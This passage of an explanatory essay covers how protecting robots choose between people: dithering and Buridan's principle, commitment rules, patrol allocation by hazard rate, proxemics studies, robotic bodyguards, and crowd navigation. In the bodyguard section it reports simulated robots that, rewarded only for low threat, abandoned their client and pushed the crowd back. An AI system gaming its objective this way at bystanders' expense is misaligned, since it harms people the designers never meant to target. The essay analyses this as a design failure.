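seconds. The rescue fails if *T* is more than 6, which means that *w* must not exceed one second.

A robot that changes direction every half second is back where it started after two seconds, having spent one second heading away from each person. It still has exactly enough time to reach either one if it stops switching between them. But the formula leaves out the time it takes to turn. If each about-turn takes 0.3 seconds, the three turns add 0.9 seconds, and the robot can no longer reach either person in time.

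Now suppose that noise breaks the tie every half second, like a coin toss. To reach someone, the robot needs eight more moves towards that person than towards the other, and it has time for twelve moves. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of twelve tosses, 184 bring it to someone in time, a success rate of 4.5%. If the robot tossed the coin once and kept to the result, it would save one person every time. The experiment's rescuer did much better than 4.5%, in part because its noise came from differences in starting position and timing, which could favour one stand-in for a whole run.

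The cost function determines whether a small lead for one person grows or disappears. After the robot moves towards Ana for half a second, it is 3.5 seconds from her and 4.5 from Ben. A rule that sends it to the nearest person favours Ana by a second, so small sensor errors won't change its direction. Minimising the sum of distances still favours neither person, so the next error can turn the robot round. Minimising the sum of squared distances is worse, because it sends the robot back to the midpoint.

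Switching between people may do no harm if the deadline is longer. The robot could reach Ana in four seconds and then Ben in another eight, so it could save both if the deadline were twelve seconds. In *Could we make a moral machine*, Winfield writes in the caption to a video from a later robot test that "our indecisive robot can save them both". The Minecraft character, which teleported between players, had even more time to spare.

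### Buridan's principle

A design that removed dithering completely would have to choose between Ana and Ben within a fixed time, whatever its starting position. *Buridan's Principle* (Lamport, 1984) argues that no physical device can do this. The name comes from the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan and the story of an ass that starves midway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

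One bale is at position 0 and the other at position 1, and the ass starts at *x*, which can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Its position after *t* seconds is *Aₜ(x)*. An ass that starts at a bale stays there, so *Aₜ(0) = 0* and *Aₜ(1) = 1*. Lamport assumes continuity, which means that a sufficiently small change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the ass is at time *t*. As *x* moves from 0 to 1, *Aₜ(x)* must therefore pass through the values in between, so there is a range of starting points from which the ass has reached neither bale. This holds for every *t*, however large, so from some starting points the ass starves before it reaches a bale.

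If Ana and Ben replace the bales and *t* is the deadline, the same reasoning shows that any controller has some starting positions from which the robot reaches neither of them in time. This holds however the controller decides, so better software can shrink the range of these positions but can't eliminate it.

Neither of two common suggestions guarantees a decision. The first is a default action, such as going to Ana whenever the software can't decide. Lamport replies that the software must then decide whether it is undecided, which is another discrete choice based on a continuous quantity. The second is to add noise, because a ball balanced on a knife edge soon falls. But random vibration is as likely to push a ball onto the balance point as off it, so the ass may still starve by accident, even though nobody can make it starve deliberately.

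Lamport also explains why this may matter little in practice. Computer engineers met the problem when a processor had to register whether a signal from another device had arrived before or after a given instant. If the circuit is properly designed, the chance that it still hasn't settled on an answer falls exponentially with time, so waiting for a few more instructions can make failure less likely than an ordinary breakdown. Comparing two numbers already stored in memory is normally safe, because each bit is clearly a zero or a one. The problem arises where continuous signals enter the machine, such as when it converts a camera image into digital form.

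The principle therefore rules out a failure rate of exactly zero, but it doesn't explain 14 failures in 33 runs. The rescuer failed because its software kept remaking its choice, even though it could easily choose within half a second.

Some of Lamport's examples can be resolved by taking more time. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road can stop, then take as long as necessary to decide whether to go left or right. A protecting robot usually can't, because it must act before the threat reaches someone. It should therefore choose early, while there is still time to recover from a delay.

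### Keeping to a choice

*The Irrational Machine* (Howard, 2025) lists ways in which robot planners waste time and traces many of them to the same causes: two plans score nearly the same, the software replans often, and nothing commits it to the plan it has begun. Rounding errors can then be enough to reverse the robot's first step. Howard demonstrates this on small grids built for the purpose, so his examples show that ordinary planning methods can switch back and forth between plans, but not how often this happens in working robots. His remedies include committing to each plan for a short time and requiring a new plan to beat the old one by some margin before replacing it.

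The simplest remedy is a tie-break. A fixed one, such as always going to the person with the lower identification number, is predictable and easy to check, but the same person loses every tie. A random one gives both people the same chance, but nobody can predict what the robot will do, and engineers can reproduce an incident only if the software has recorded the draw. A reader of Winfield's post pointed out that in Isaac Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot that judges two harms exactly equal chooses at random and then sticks to its choice.

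The robot has to stick with its choice, because a tie-break alone only moves the point at which it dithers. Suppose the software sends the robot to Ana whenever the two danger scores are within 0.2 of each other, and otherwise to whoever is in more danger. The robot won't dither when the scores are equal, but if Ben's score is almost exactly 0.2 higher than Ana's, sensor noise will push the difference back and forth across 0.2, and the robot will keep switching between them.

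A switching threshold keeps the robot on its current target unless another is better by a set margin. If the software estimates each arrival time to within 0.2 seconds, errors can change the difference between two estimates by up to 0.4 seconds, so a margin of 0.5 seconds stops these errors alone from turning the robot round. But the robot will also ignore real differences smaller than the margin. With a deadline of six seconds, it would continue towards someone 6.1 seconds away even if it could reach someone else in 5.8.

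The margin must apply when the robot leaves a target, not when it chooses one. Howard describes planners that add a small penalty for starting to move. When two routes are nearly equal, waiting one more cycle can score slightly better than taking either, so the robot keeps planning without moving.

Rohlfshagen and Bryson (2010), in *Flexible latching*, measured how large a margin has to be. Their simulated agents had to travel between food and water, and could groom companions or explore only when they were neither hungry nor thirsty. Agents that stopped eating as soon as they were no longer hungry were soon hungry again, so they spent the whole simulation going between food and water and never groomed or explored. Adding a margin of 10 extra units of energy to store before leaving changed almost nothing. With a margin of 100 units, they spent about 2,500 of the 5,000 time steps grooming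 and exploring. Girard also reports that a physical robot that had to "survive" in a laboratory dithered less when its selection mechanism imitated part of the vertebrate brain than when it always took the highest-scoring action.

A stronger remedy is a commitment rule, which keeps the robot on its chosen target unless a stated condition is met. Without such a condition, the robot may stay with a target it can no longer help. Suppose it sets off towards Ana and finds a locked gate in the way. If it finds the gate after half a second, it can still turn round and reach Ben in time, after five seconds. If it finds the gate after a second and a half, it would reach him after seven seconds, which is too late. A robot that never reconsidered would lose both people in either case.

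Rohlfshagen and Bryson tested this effect by interrupting their agents. With five interruptions during each activity, agents that always returned to the same need performed 1,028 useful actions on average, compared with 2,666 for agents that reconsidered their priorities after an interruption. In a harsher version where agents could die, two interruptions produced a death figure of 4,551 for agents that always returned to the same need and 861 for those that reconsidered. The paper gives no unit, but each condition had only 75 agents, so these figures are presumably time steps lost to death out of 5,000.

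They then let a critically urgent need interrupt another of equal priority. This cut the death figure from 861 to 417 with two interruptions and from 1,143 to 472 with three, but raised it from 0 to 60 with one. The differences were only weakly significant. These agents were looking after themselves, so the figures don't carry over to rescue. Still, the results favour reconsidering only when something important has changed, rather than constantly or never.

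For a protecting robot, a commitment rule could release it from its target in any of three cases:

- The person is now safe.
- Several readings in a row show that the robot will arrive too late, and it can still reach someone else in time.
- Someone else faces a much greater harm, by a margin set in advance, and the robot can still prevent it.

The last two conditions check that there is someone else to save. In the example, the robot can no longer reach Ben in time once it has travelled towards Ana for more than a second. If a noisy estimate then puts its arrival at 6.1 seconds, it should still continue towards Ana, because the estimate may be wrong and turning back can't save Ben. Requiring several readings also delays the decision. At two readings a second, waiting for three of them to agree takes a second, which is all the spare time there is. A robot with deadlines this short needs faster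 sensing or a less cautious test.

Sometimes the robot can put off the choice and still make progress. *Multi-Agent Deferred-Decision Trajectory Optimization with Anytime-Valid Target Retention for Moving Candidates*, a 2026 paper, plans routes for a team that must intercept one target without knowing which of several moving candidates it is. The agents advance while keeping the alternatives open, and the method limits the probability that they ever rule out the true target. The paper demonstrates the method on simulated underwater vehicles.

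How much this helps depends on where the people are. If Ana and Ben are each four seconds away but only 60 degrees apart, the robot can head between them for two seconds and still reach either one in a total of about 4.5 seconds. If they are in opposite directions, every second of delay adds at least a second to the time needed to reach one or both of them. Deferring the choice is most useful when the software is unsure which of them is in danger. If both are certainly in danger, more information may not break the tie, and the robot loses time by waiting for it.

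### Patrol as slower switching

A robot on patrol also divides its time between people, but it changes target on a schedule. Suppose it visits ten people in turn, watches each for 5 seconds and takes 8 seconds to travel to the next. A full round takes 130 seconds, including 80 seconds of travel, so the robot watches each person 3.8% of the time. If travel were instant, a round would take 50 seconds and the robot would watch each person 10% of the time.

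Longer visits waste less time on travel but leave longer gaps. If the robot watched each person for 20 seconds, it would be with each one 7.1% of the time but would leave each alone for 260 seconds at a stretch instead of 125.

*Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment* (Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues, 2026) calculates how long a patroller searching for hidden attackers should stay at each location. In an example with two locations, raising the travel time from one unit to three increased the best visit length from 2.7 units to 3.7, but reduced the share of time spent searching each location from 36.5% to 27.7%. The paper also proves that if the patroller visits a place twice in each round, the average time to detect an attack there is shortest when the visits are equally long and evenly spaced. For locations along a line, such as people on a path, it shows that searching on the way back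 as well is better than returning to the start without stopping.

None of this determines how often each person should get a visit when some face more danger than others. Let *hᵢ* be the hazard rate of person *i*, the average number of dangerous events they face per day, and let *vᵢ* be the number of visits they get per day. Assume that events happen at random times, that a visit ends whatever danger it finds, and that harm grows steadily until then. If visits are evenly spaced, the gap between them is *1/vᵢ* days. An event is equally likely to begin at any point in the gap, so it lasts for half a gap on average. Ignoring the few events that begin while the robot is already there, the total expected delay per day is:

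*D = h₁/(2v₁) + h₂/(2v₂) + … + hₙ/(2vₙ)*

Each visit takes a certain amount of time, including travel, so the total number of visits per day is fixed at some number *V*. If one more visit a day would save more delay for Ben than for Ana, the robot could reduce the total by moving a visit from her to him. At the minimum, an extra visit must therefore save the same amount for everyone. The saving from a small increase in *vᵢ* is *hᵢ/(2vᵢ²)* per visit. Setting this to the same value for everyone makes *vᵢ²* proportional to *hᵢ*, and so:

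*vᵢ = V√hᵢ / (√h₁ + √h₂ + … + √hₙ)*

The robot should visit each person in proportion to the square root of their hazard rate, so someone who faces four times as much danger should get twice as many visits. The square root also reduces the effect of errors, because a designer who overestimates a person's hazard rate fourfold will only double that person's share of visits relative to the others.

Suppose nine of the ten people face one event a day and the tenth faces four. Each visit takes 13 seconds, including travel. The table compares three ways of allocating the visits, assuming the robot can space them evenly without extra travel.

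| Visits in proportion to | Average delay for each of the nine | Average delay for the tenth | Total delay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (equal visits) | 65 s | 65 s | 845 s |
| Square root of hazard rate | 71.5 s | 35.8 s | 786.5 s |
| Hazard rate | 84.5 s | 21.1 s | 845 s |

Sending the robot to people in proportion to their danger produces exactly the same total delay as equal visits, for any set of hazard rates under these assumptions. The square-root rule reduces the total by 7% here, and would reduce it by 67% if the tenth person faced 100 events a day.

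Equal visits can still be right under a different aim. *Practical Handling of Dynamic Environments in Decentralised Multi-Robot Patrol* (2025) describes the usual goal of robot patrol as minimizing average or maximum idleness, the time between successive visits to a place. Equal visits minimize maximum idleness. *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring* (2026) instead gives places different weights and minimizes the largest weighted delay. If the weights are hazard rates, the robot visits places in proportion to their hazard, as in the last row of the table.

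The square-root rule is an equal-weight rule, because it counts a second of delay the same whoever suffers it. But under this rule the robot keeps visiting everyone who faces some danger, while under the earlier equal-weight rule it left Ana alone all day. The results differ because late help is still useful in this model. The first few visits to a neglected person save a lot of delay and later ones save less, so dividing visits among people reduces the total delay.

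The calculation also assumes that hazards don't respond to the patrol. This is reasonable for falls and fainting, but an attacker may choose the least protected person. Mellor and colleagues therefore minimize the longest expected detection time across all locations. If travel is instant, the patroller should spend more time in places where attacks are harder to detect, so that the expected detection time is the same everywhere. Mellor and colleagues assume that attackers can't tell where the patroller is at any given moment. An attacker who sees the robot leave could defeat an evenly spaced patrol by acting just afterwards.

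Patrolling works poorly against fast threats. If an event causes harm five seconds after it begins, a robot on the 130-second round prevents the harm only if it is already with that person or arrives within those five seconds. That covers 10 seconds in every 130, or one event in thirteen. Against such threats, the number of events prevented rises in direct proportion to the number of visits, and the equal-weight rule again sends the robot to stay with whoever faces the most danger.

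## How close a protecting robot may come to people

A patrolling robot usually arrives too late when a threat develops within seconds, so a designer may prefer to keep it close to the people it protects. How close depends on how much warning it gets. With five seconds' warning, the robot in the ten-person example had a reach of 7.5 m. If someone nearby lunges, it may get only one second, and its software may need half of that to recognize the attack. Its reach is then 0.75 m, and few people would let a stranger stand that close to them all day.

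### Hall's distance zones

Proxemics is the study of the distances people keep from one another and from robots. The anthropologist Edward Hall gave the field its name, and in *The Hidden Dimension* (1966) he divided the space around a person into four zones:

- intimate, up to about 46 cm, for the closest relationships;
- personal, from 46 cm to 1.2 m, for family and close friends;
- social, from 1.2 m to 3.6 m, for acquaintances;
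- public, beyond 3.6 m, for public occasions.

Robot designers often borrow these figures, but Hall drew them mainly from middle-class adults in the north-eastern United States, and they describe distances between people, such as friends or acquaintances, rather than between people and robots. In experiments with various robots, the average distance people found comfortable has ranged from about 0.25 m to 1.8 m, which spans three of the four zones. Even for the same robot, the wheeled, two-armed PR2, averages were 0.25 to 0.52 m in one experiment and 0.94 m in another, in which people talked with the robot.

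Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026) point out in *CALM* that the existing safety standards for driverless trucks and industrial robots deal with physical hazards but don't specify when a physically safe approach becomes unacceptable to the person being approached.

### What changes the distance people want

Takayama and Pantofaru (2009), in *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*, compared people with and without experience of robots, and turned the robot's head towards either their faces or their legs. People who had experience with robots or pets kept a smaller personal space. When the head pointed at their faces, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. More agreeable people approached the robot more closely.

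A later laboratory experiment with the humanoid robot Wakamaru suggests that the effect of a robot's gaze depends on whether people like the robot. The experimenters varied how likeable the robot was and whether it met people's eyes. People who disliked it kept further away when it looked at them more, while people who liked it did not change their distance.

In *Understanding Dynamic Human-Robot Proxemics in the Case of Four-Legged Canine-Inspired Robots*, Xu, Meng and colleagues (2023) used motion capture to measure how close people came to a robot while busy with another task. The 32 participants, aged 19 to 37, carried a cup across a room while Boston Dynamics' robot dog, Spot, walked past or stood still. Each participant made the trip eight times, once for every combination of four kinds of movement and two kinds of gaze.

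On average, participants came within 1.10 m of Spot when it walked forwards or backwards, 1.28 m when it stood still and 1.35 m when it walked sideways. When Spot pointed its camera arm at them, the average rose from 1.10 m to 1.32 m. Some participants found the motionless robot suspicious, as if it might suddenly move.

This is awkward for a guard, which spends much of its time standing still and watching people. Fixed cameras facing in all directions would let a robot keep watch without turning towards anyone, but people would then find it harder to tell whom it was watching.

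Gao and colleagues tested how a robot's arm posture affects how close people are comfortable letting it come. Their 41 participants sat in a chair while a Booster T1, a humanoid 1.18 m tall, walked straight towards them at 0.4 m/s. Each participant clicked a mouse to stop the robot at the closest distance they found comfortable. They repeated this for four robot arm postures, in a room 2.5 m wide and again in one 5 m wide.

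| How far the hands reached in front of the torso | Average stopping distance, narrow room | Average stopping distance, wide room | Distance that satisfied 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 62 cm | 66 cm | 88 cm |
| 25 cm | 68 cm | 76 cm | 118 cm |
| 35 cm | 76 cm | 79 cm | 126 cm |
| 45 cm | 98 cm | 98 cm | 147 cm |

The distances run from the centre of the robot to the centre of the chair, so the length of the arms accounts for part of the increase. With its arms straight out, the robot reached 45 cm further forward, but people stopped it only 31 to 36 cm further away. Its hands therefore ended up 9 to 14 cm closer to them than its chest had been with its arms down. A robot that measures its distance from its own centre could easily miss this.

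Stopping distance doesn't capture all discomfort. Gao and colleagues' participants felt slightly less comfortable in the narrow room, but they didn't stop the robot detectably sooner there. *Safe Spot* (2024) found a similar gap between feelings and behaviour when it compared dominant and submissive appearances for a four-legged robot. People felt safer with the submissive version but walked around both in the same way, so a designer who tracked only where people walk would miss the effect of appearance.

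A robot's speed and direction of approach also affect how close it may come. *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot Pedestrian Encounters* (2026) reviews experiments in which pedestrians wanted more passing distance from faster robots and still felt less comfortable. A robot that can move faster can wait further away, but it should keep that speed for emergencies. In *Investigating the Proxemics Shape in Social Navigation*, people wanted more room when a robot approached from the front than from behind, whether they were sitting or standing. That does not justify approaching from behind, because people may not notice the robot until it is very close. Very human-like robots may also need more room, according to earlier work cited in *SensHRPS* (2025), a study of the tall humanoid Ameca.

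None of these experiments tested a robot guarding the participants. People generally let a robot come closer for a physical task than when it has nothing to do with them, so they might also let a robot come closer to guard them. Bystanders have no such reason to let it approach, and they may mistake a security robot that rushes at them for an attacker. In the United States, a perceived physical threat can be enough to justify self-defence against a robot, even if the robot would never have hurt anybody.

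### Why one radius treats people unequally

Suppose a designer programs the Booster T1, with its arms down, to stop 88 cm from everyone. One person in five would prefer it to stop farther away and will feel crowded each time. Most of the others get more room than they asked for. The same distance leaves people unequally comfortable, much as equal attention time left Ana and Ben unequally safe.

A single radius also doesn't account for what the robot is doing. Gao and colleagues estimate that about 8% of people would have stopped the robot by the time it was 1.10 m away if its arms were down, compared with 36% if its arms were fully extended.

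Giving each person their preferred distance makes comfort more equal but protection less equal. In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who prefer to stay anywhere from 0.30 to 1.20 m clear of a robot. A robot moving at 1.5 metres a second takes 0.6 seconds longer to reach someone 1.20 m away than someone 0.30 m away. This delay hardly matters with five seconds' warning, but it uses up more than half of a one-second warning. People who want more room should know that it may reduce their protection.

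Culture accounts for some of the variation. Tan and colleagues cite one study that found cultural differences in the distances people keep from humanoids, and another that compared how people in the United States and Israel avoid collisions. Evidence on age is weaker. Everyone in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues was aged 18 to 44, so neither result can safely guide a robot in a school or a care home. In earlier trials with a wheeled robot, children mostly stayed within Hall's personal zone, but adults followed no clear pattern.

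Experience with robots is no better a guide to how much distance people want. Takayama and Pantofaru found that it reduced that distance. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the 12 participants with robot experience stayed slightly further away (1.24 m) than the other 20 (1.16 m), though the difference could easily be chance. Some of the 12 explained that they knew about software bugs. A rule that let robots come closer to experienced people could therefore let them come too close for some.

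There is even less evidence on disability. Tan and colleagues include a group of 45 simulated pedestrians who need mobility support, but based them on written personas and a language model's answers, not on measurements of disabled people. The experiments with real participants are also hard to apply here, because participants could restore a comfortable distance themselves by walking around the robot or clicking a mouse. A patient in bed or a wheelchair user in a narrow corridor may not be able to move away, so a robot that relies on people to do so will come closest to those who can't.

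### The space inside a conversation

People who stop to talk usually form a rough circle, facing inwards. The psychologist Adam Kendon called the space in the middle the o-space. Everyone in the group has access to it. Outsiders normally walk around it, even though it may lie outside every member's personal space.

Suppose four people stand talking, evenly spaced around a circle 2.5 m across, and the software gives each of them a comfort zone with a radius of 88 cm. Halfway between two neighbours, the robot's centre is just over 88 cm from each of them. In the middle of the circle, it is 1.25 m from all four. The robot can therefore enter between two people, cross the circle and leave on the other side without entering anyone's zone. The total intrusion is zero, so the software routes the robot through the conversation because going around would take longer.

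Changing how the software combines the zones won't fix this. In *How to Count Multiple Personal-Space Intrusions in Social Robot Navigation*, Lindner proposes four ways to combine several intrusions and asks whether a robot should intrude on one person to avoid intruding on many. That question matters when a robot has to pass between a group and someone standing alone. But if the robot enters no one's zone, there is nothing to combine. Larger zones would close the gaps between neighbours, but distances alone can't distinguish a conversation from four strangers standing in the same places with their backs to each other, so the larger zones would also block the robot from passing the strangers.

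The software therefore needs data on which way people are facing. It can mark a point about 1.25 m in front of each person and, if several of these points nearly coincide, treat the space around those points as occupied. It then adds a separate penalty for entering that space.

This penalty matters even for a protecting robot that isn't passing through. Minimizing squared distance to the people would send the robot to their average position, which here is the exact centre of the conversation. A penalty only for entering individual comfort zones would not move it, because the centre lies outside all of them.

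### Robot bodyguards

Research on robot bodyguards takes the opposite approach to equal weighting. The robots protect one client, and other people matter only as possible attackers. Bhatia, Solmaz and colleagues (2016), in *Controlling the movement of robotic bodyguards for maximal physical protection*, wrote movement rules for single robots and teams and tested them in simulation. Later work builds on their measure of threat:

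*T = e^(−A·d/B)*

Here *T* is the probability that a bystander could successfully assault the client, and *d* is the distance between them. The positive constants *A* and *B* set how quickly the threat falls with distance. The formula applies only if the bystander can see the client and is within a set safe distance; otherwise the threat is zero.

A robot can reduce the threat by standing in a bystander's line of sight. What remains is the residual threat, *R*. Sheikh and Bölöni (2019), in *Universal Policies to Learn Them All*, combine it for *k* bystanders as follows:

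*Total threat = 1 − (1 − R₁)(1 − R₂) … (1 − Rₖ)*

Each bracket is the chance that one bystander doesn't succeed. If the bystanders act independently, multiplying the brackets gives the chance that none of them succeeds. Subtracting that product from one gives the chance that at least one does. Adding this chance up over time gives the cumulative residual threat, which the robots try to minimize.

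If *A/B* is 1 per metre and ten people stand 2 m from the client, each has a threat of 0.14 and the total is 0.77, even though they are only standing there. Four robots that each completely block one person's view lower the total to 0.58. Pushing all ten people back by a metre instead lowers it to 0.40, so by this measure pushing the crowd back works better than shielding the client.

Simulated bodyguards learned to do something similar. In *Designing a Multi-Objective Reward Function for Creating Teams of Robotic Bodyguards*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2018) used reinforcement learning to train teams of two to four robots to protect a client among ten bystanders. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher score, called the reward. When the reward depended only on the threat, the robots left the client's side and kept the threat low by "attacking"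 the crowd.

The researchers then added a distance term, which the later papers combine with the residual threat:

*Reward = −α × (total threat) + β × D*

*D* is zero while the robot stays between a minimum and a maximum distance from the client, and −1 otherwise. The positive numbers *α* and *β* set the importance of each part. With *D* included, the robots stayed near the client. *The Emergence of Complex Bodyguard Behavior Through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2018) describes three robots that learned to surround the client and gather on the side where bystanders were closest.

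The distance term keeps the robots from chasing people across the room, but it doesn't account for bystanders. A robot can crowd someone without penalty if it stays within the permitted range of distances from the client. *Emergence of Scenario-Appropriate Collaborative Behaviors for Teams of Robotic Bodyguards* (Sheikh and Bölöni, 2018) lists social norms and unobtrusiveness among its goals, yet the reward contains only the threat and the distance from the client. The simulated client slows down or stops before entering a bystander's personal space, but the robots have no such rule.

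The published version of that work compares three methods, each with four robots and ten bystanders. The first is Bhatia and colleagues' hand-written rule for teams, the second trains a separate policy for each setting, and the third trains one policy for all four settings. In the red-carpet setting, a single bystander breaks through the line to reach the client. Sheikh and Bölöni (2019) report these average residual threats:

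| Setting | Hand-written rule | Separate policies | One policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random destinations | 3.86 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Shopping mall | 2.94 | 1.57 | 1.25 |
| Street | 2.75 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Red carpet | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Learning reduced the threat substantially, and the single policy cut it by 92% on the street. But policies trained in only one setting often failed in another. In *Universal Policies*, robots trained on the red carpet had a threat score of 3.24 in the shopping mall, about twice the 1.57 of robots trained in the mall. These figures don't measure how often the robots blocked, crowded or pushed bystanders, so we can't tell from them how much of the client's extra safety came from doing so.

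A reward could penalize robots for disturbing bystanders. *Robots in crowds* (Bölöni, Khan and Arif, 2013) describes three ways a robot can disturb people in a marketplace: entering their personal space, blocking their path and touching them. A designer could score the total disturbance to each bystander *j* as *sⱼ* and subtract *γ(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ)* from the reward, where *γ* sets how much bystanders matter. The rule can't ban these disturbances outright because a robot can't move through a dense enough crowd without breaking some norms, as Bölöni and colleagues note. If *γ* is very large, the robots will abandon the client to avoid bothering anyone.

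### When everyone is a client

A robot that must protect everyone in the crowd can't divide people into a client and possible attackers. If a designer applied the threat formula to all of them, each person would count as a threat to every other. With eleven people, the robot would add up 110 threats, one in each direction for every pair. The total would be lowest when nobody was near or in sight of anyone else, so the robot would have a reason to separate friends. A mother carrying her child would have the highest possible score, because the distance between them is zero.

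The formula goes wrong because it treats nearness as evidence of danger. One correction is to multiply each person's threat by the probability that they are trying to hurt someone. If that probability is one in a thousand for each of the ten bystanders, their total threat at 2 m falls from 0.77 to 0.0014. Pushing them all back a metre would reduce it by only a further 0.0009, and even a small penalty for intruding on ten people could outweigh that gain. The robot would still have a strong reason to step between the client and someone running at the client with a knife.

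The estimate should depend on what people do. If the software learned it from clothing, age or skin colour, the robot would crowd some people more than others for no good reason, even if its cost function weighted everyone equally.

### Setting the approach distance

Designers can set the distance in five steps:

1. Calculate how much room the robot needs to stop without hitting anyone, given its speed, brakes and sensing delay. Comfort measurements can't replace this limit.
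2. Measure comfortable distances using the actual robot, at the speeds and in the postures it will use, among the kinds of people it will meet. Choose what share of people the distance must satisfy, and check each group separately. If wheelchair users are a tenth of the population, a distance that satisfies 80% of people overall could be too short for every one of them.
3. Use the larger of these two distances as the ordinary limit. Keep the robot out of conversations, and let people ask for more or less room.
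4. Compare the limit with the robot's reach for each kind of threat. If the reach is too short, look for earlier warning or a higher emergency speed, or ask the person to accept a closer guard. If none of these works, tell people that the robot doesn't protect them against that threat.
5. Decide what level of danger allows the robot to cross the comfort limit.

For the last step, let *p* be the probability that the danger is real and *e* the increase in the chance of preventing it if the robot moves in. Let *H* be the harm and *C* the cost of moving in, including any risk of injury from the robot. Entering personal space is worthwhile only if:

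*p × e × H > C*

The designer should compare moving in with the best the robot could do from outside, such as shouting a warning. Suppose moving in raises the chance of preventing a serious injury from 10% to 70%, so *e* is 0.6, and the designer rates the injury as 1,000 times as bad as an unwanted intrusion. The robot should then move in if the chance that the danger is real is more than one in 600. If a sudden approach also has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an equally serious injury, the expected harm from moving in doubles and the threshold rises to one in 300.

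At that threshold, 299 of every 300 approaches would be false alarms. A designer might accept this for a rare event but not for one that the software flags every hour, especially if the false alarms keep falling on the same people. Later intrusions may also do more harm than the first, because people start to avoid the robot or ignore its warnings. The threshold should therefore rise as intrusions accumulate.

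When the robot moves in, it should use the least intrusive approach that still gets it there in time. Gao and colleagues calculated that their humanoid could stop at 1.47 m with its arms extended, lower them and continue to 1.10 m without exceeding a 20% chance that the person would stop it. A robot with one second to act has no time to stop and lower its arms, so it should keep them down while it waits. After the danger has passed, it should move back to the ordinary limit and record what made it approach, so its operators can check how often the danger was real and correct the estimate of *p*.

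## How robots pass through crowds without freezing or pushing people aside

A protecting robot may have to cross a crowd to reach the person in danger, and in a dense crowd it can't keep a comfortable distance from everyone. Engineers use the term social navigation for moving among people in a way that is safe, comfortable and predictable for them. A robot can fail at this by stopping when there is a way through, or by getting through only because people jump aside. The best-known way to keep a robot from stopping relies on people making room for it.

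### Why robots freeze

A cautious planner predicts where each person might be at every future moment and keeps the robot out of all those places. Predictions become less certain further ahead, so the area to avoid grows. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) named this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

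Suppose two people stand 3 m apart and the robot has to pass between them. Its centre must stay at least 0.65 m from the centre of each person, which is the robot's radius plus a person's. If the software allows for each person moving 0.3 metres a second in any direction, the distance it must keep from each of them *t* seconds ahead is:

*0.65 + 0.3t* metres

The gap looks closed when twice this distance exceeds 3 m, which happens after about 2.8 seconds. At 1.5 m/s the robot covers 4.25 m in that time, so it treats any 3 m gap more than 4.25 m away as blocked. The same gap would look open again if the robot moved closer, but it never does if its planner requires a complete safe route before setting off.

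One fix is to cap the uncertainty. If the software never allows for more than 0.3 m of movement, the robot must keep 0.95 m from each person and the gap stays open at any range. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that this works only in fairly sparse crowds. Even if the software predicted everyone's path exactly, each extra person would leave less space for the robot. Two people walking side by side 1.2 m apart block the robot even with no uncertainty, because it needs a 1.3 m gap.

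### Predicting that people will make room

People get through such crowds because they adjust to one another. Trautman's remedy is to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, using a method called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole curves, which in this case are walking paths. The software repeats four steps:

1. It estimates which paths each person might take from their recent movements, and which paths the robot might take to its goal.
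2. It draws many combinations, each containing one path for every person and one for the robot.
3. It lowers the weight of combinations in which any two of them come close. For each pair at each moment, it multiplies the weight by *1 − αe^(−d²/2h²)*, where *d* is the distance between them, *h* sets the safety margin and *α* sets how strongly closeness counts.
4. It finds the most probable combination, and the robot takes the first step of its own path in it.

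If *α* is 0.99 and *h* is 0.5 m, the multiplier is 0.01 when two paths meet and 0.87 when they are a metre apart. The two people walking side by side need to shift only 5 cm each to let the robot through. Paths shifted this little are almost as likely as straight ones, so the software no longer treats the way as blocked.

Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, tested the method in a California Institute of Technology cafeteria at lunchtime. A wheeled robot, in a sun hat to make it easier to notice, had to travel 6 m among five to thirty diners. If it came within a metre of someone and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision, an operator stopped it and the run counted as unsafe.

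| Planner | Runs | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts each person separately | 126 | 63% |
| Predicts people and robot together | 89 | 28% |
| Predicts them together, with several possible destinations per person | 108 | 19% |

The planner that predicted people separately often made the robot creep along the walls, where its steering wasn't precise enough. That planner also faced denser crowds. If the planner in the last row had faced the same mix of densities, its unsafe share would have been about 32%, judging by its failure rate at each density, which is still only about half the other planner's 63%.

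The researchers also tried a simpler planner that drove straight ahead and slowed down for people. It was safe by design but made no progress above 0.55 people per square metre. Above 0.8, when people stood nearly shoulder to shoulder, the planners in the table also failed consistently.

An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot throughout. Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd, so the comparison between planners is more reliable than the rates themselves. They also didn't measure how far diners stepped out of the robot's way. *Minimally-intrusive Navigation in Dense Crowds with Integrated Macro and Micro-level Dynamics* (2023) points out that a robot can make pedestrians leave their intended paths and walk further, and can change the flow of a whole crowd. So a planner could look safer because people moved out of the robot's way more.

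### When people don't yield

Trautman considered a version of his method that predicts everyone will give way whatever the robot does, but rejected it because it would make the robot obnoxious and potentially dangerous. In the version he chose, the robot also gives way, and new observations override its prediction that people will cooperate. If someone doesn't move as the robot approaches, it goes around them.

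This correction takes time and space. A wheelchair user between two tables may be unable to move aside, and someone looking at a phone may not notice the robot. The software detects this only when the robot is close, so near misses are most likely with the people least able to avoid it.

In simulations, a robot's success can depend heavily on whether people yield to it. A widely used method called ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) assumes that everyone does their share of avoiding collisions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, found that a robot using ORCA reached its goal in 99% of tests when the simulated people avoided it. When they ignored it, the robot reached its goal in 43% of tests and hit someone in the other 57%.

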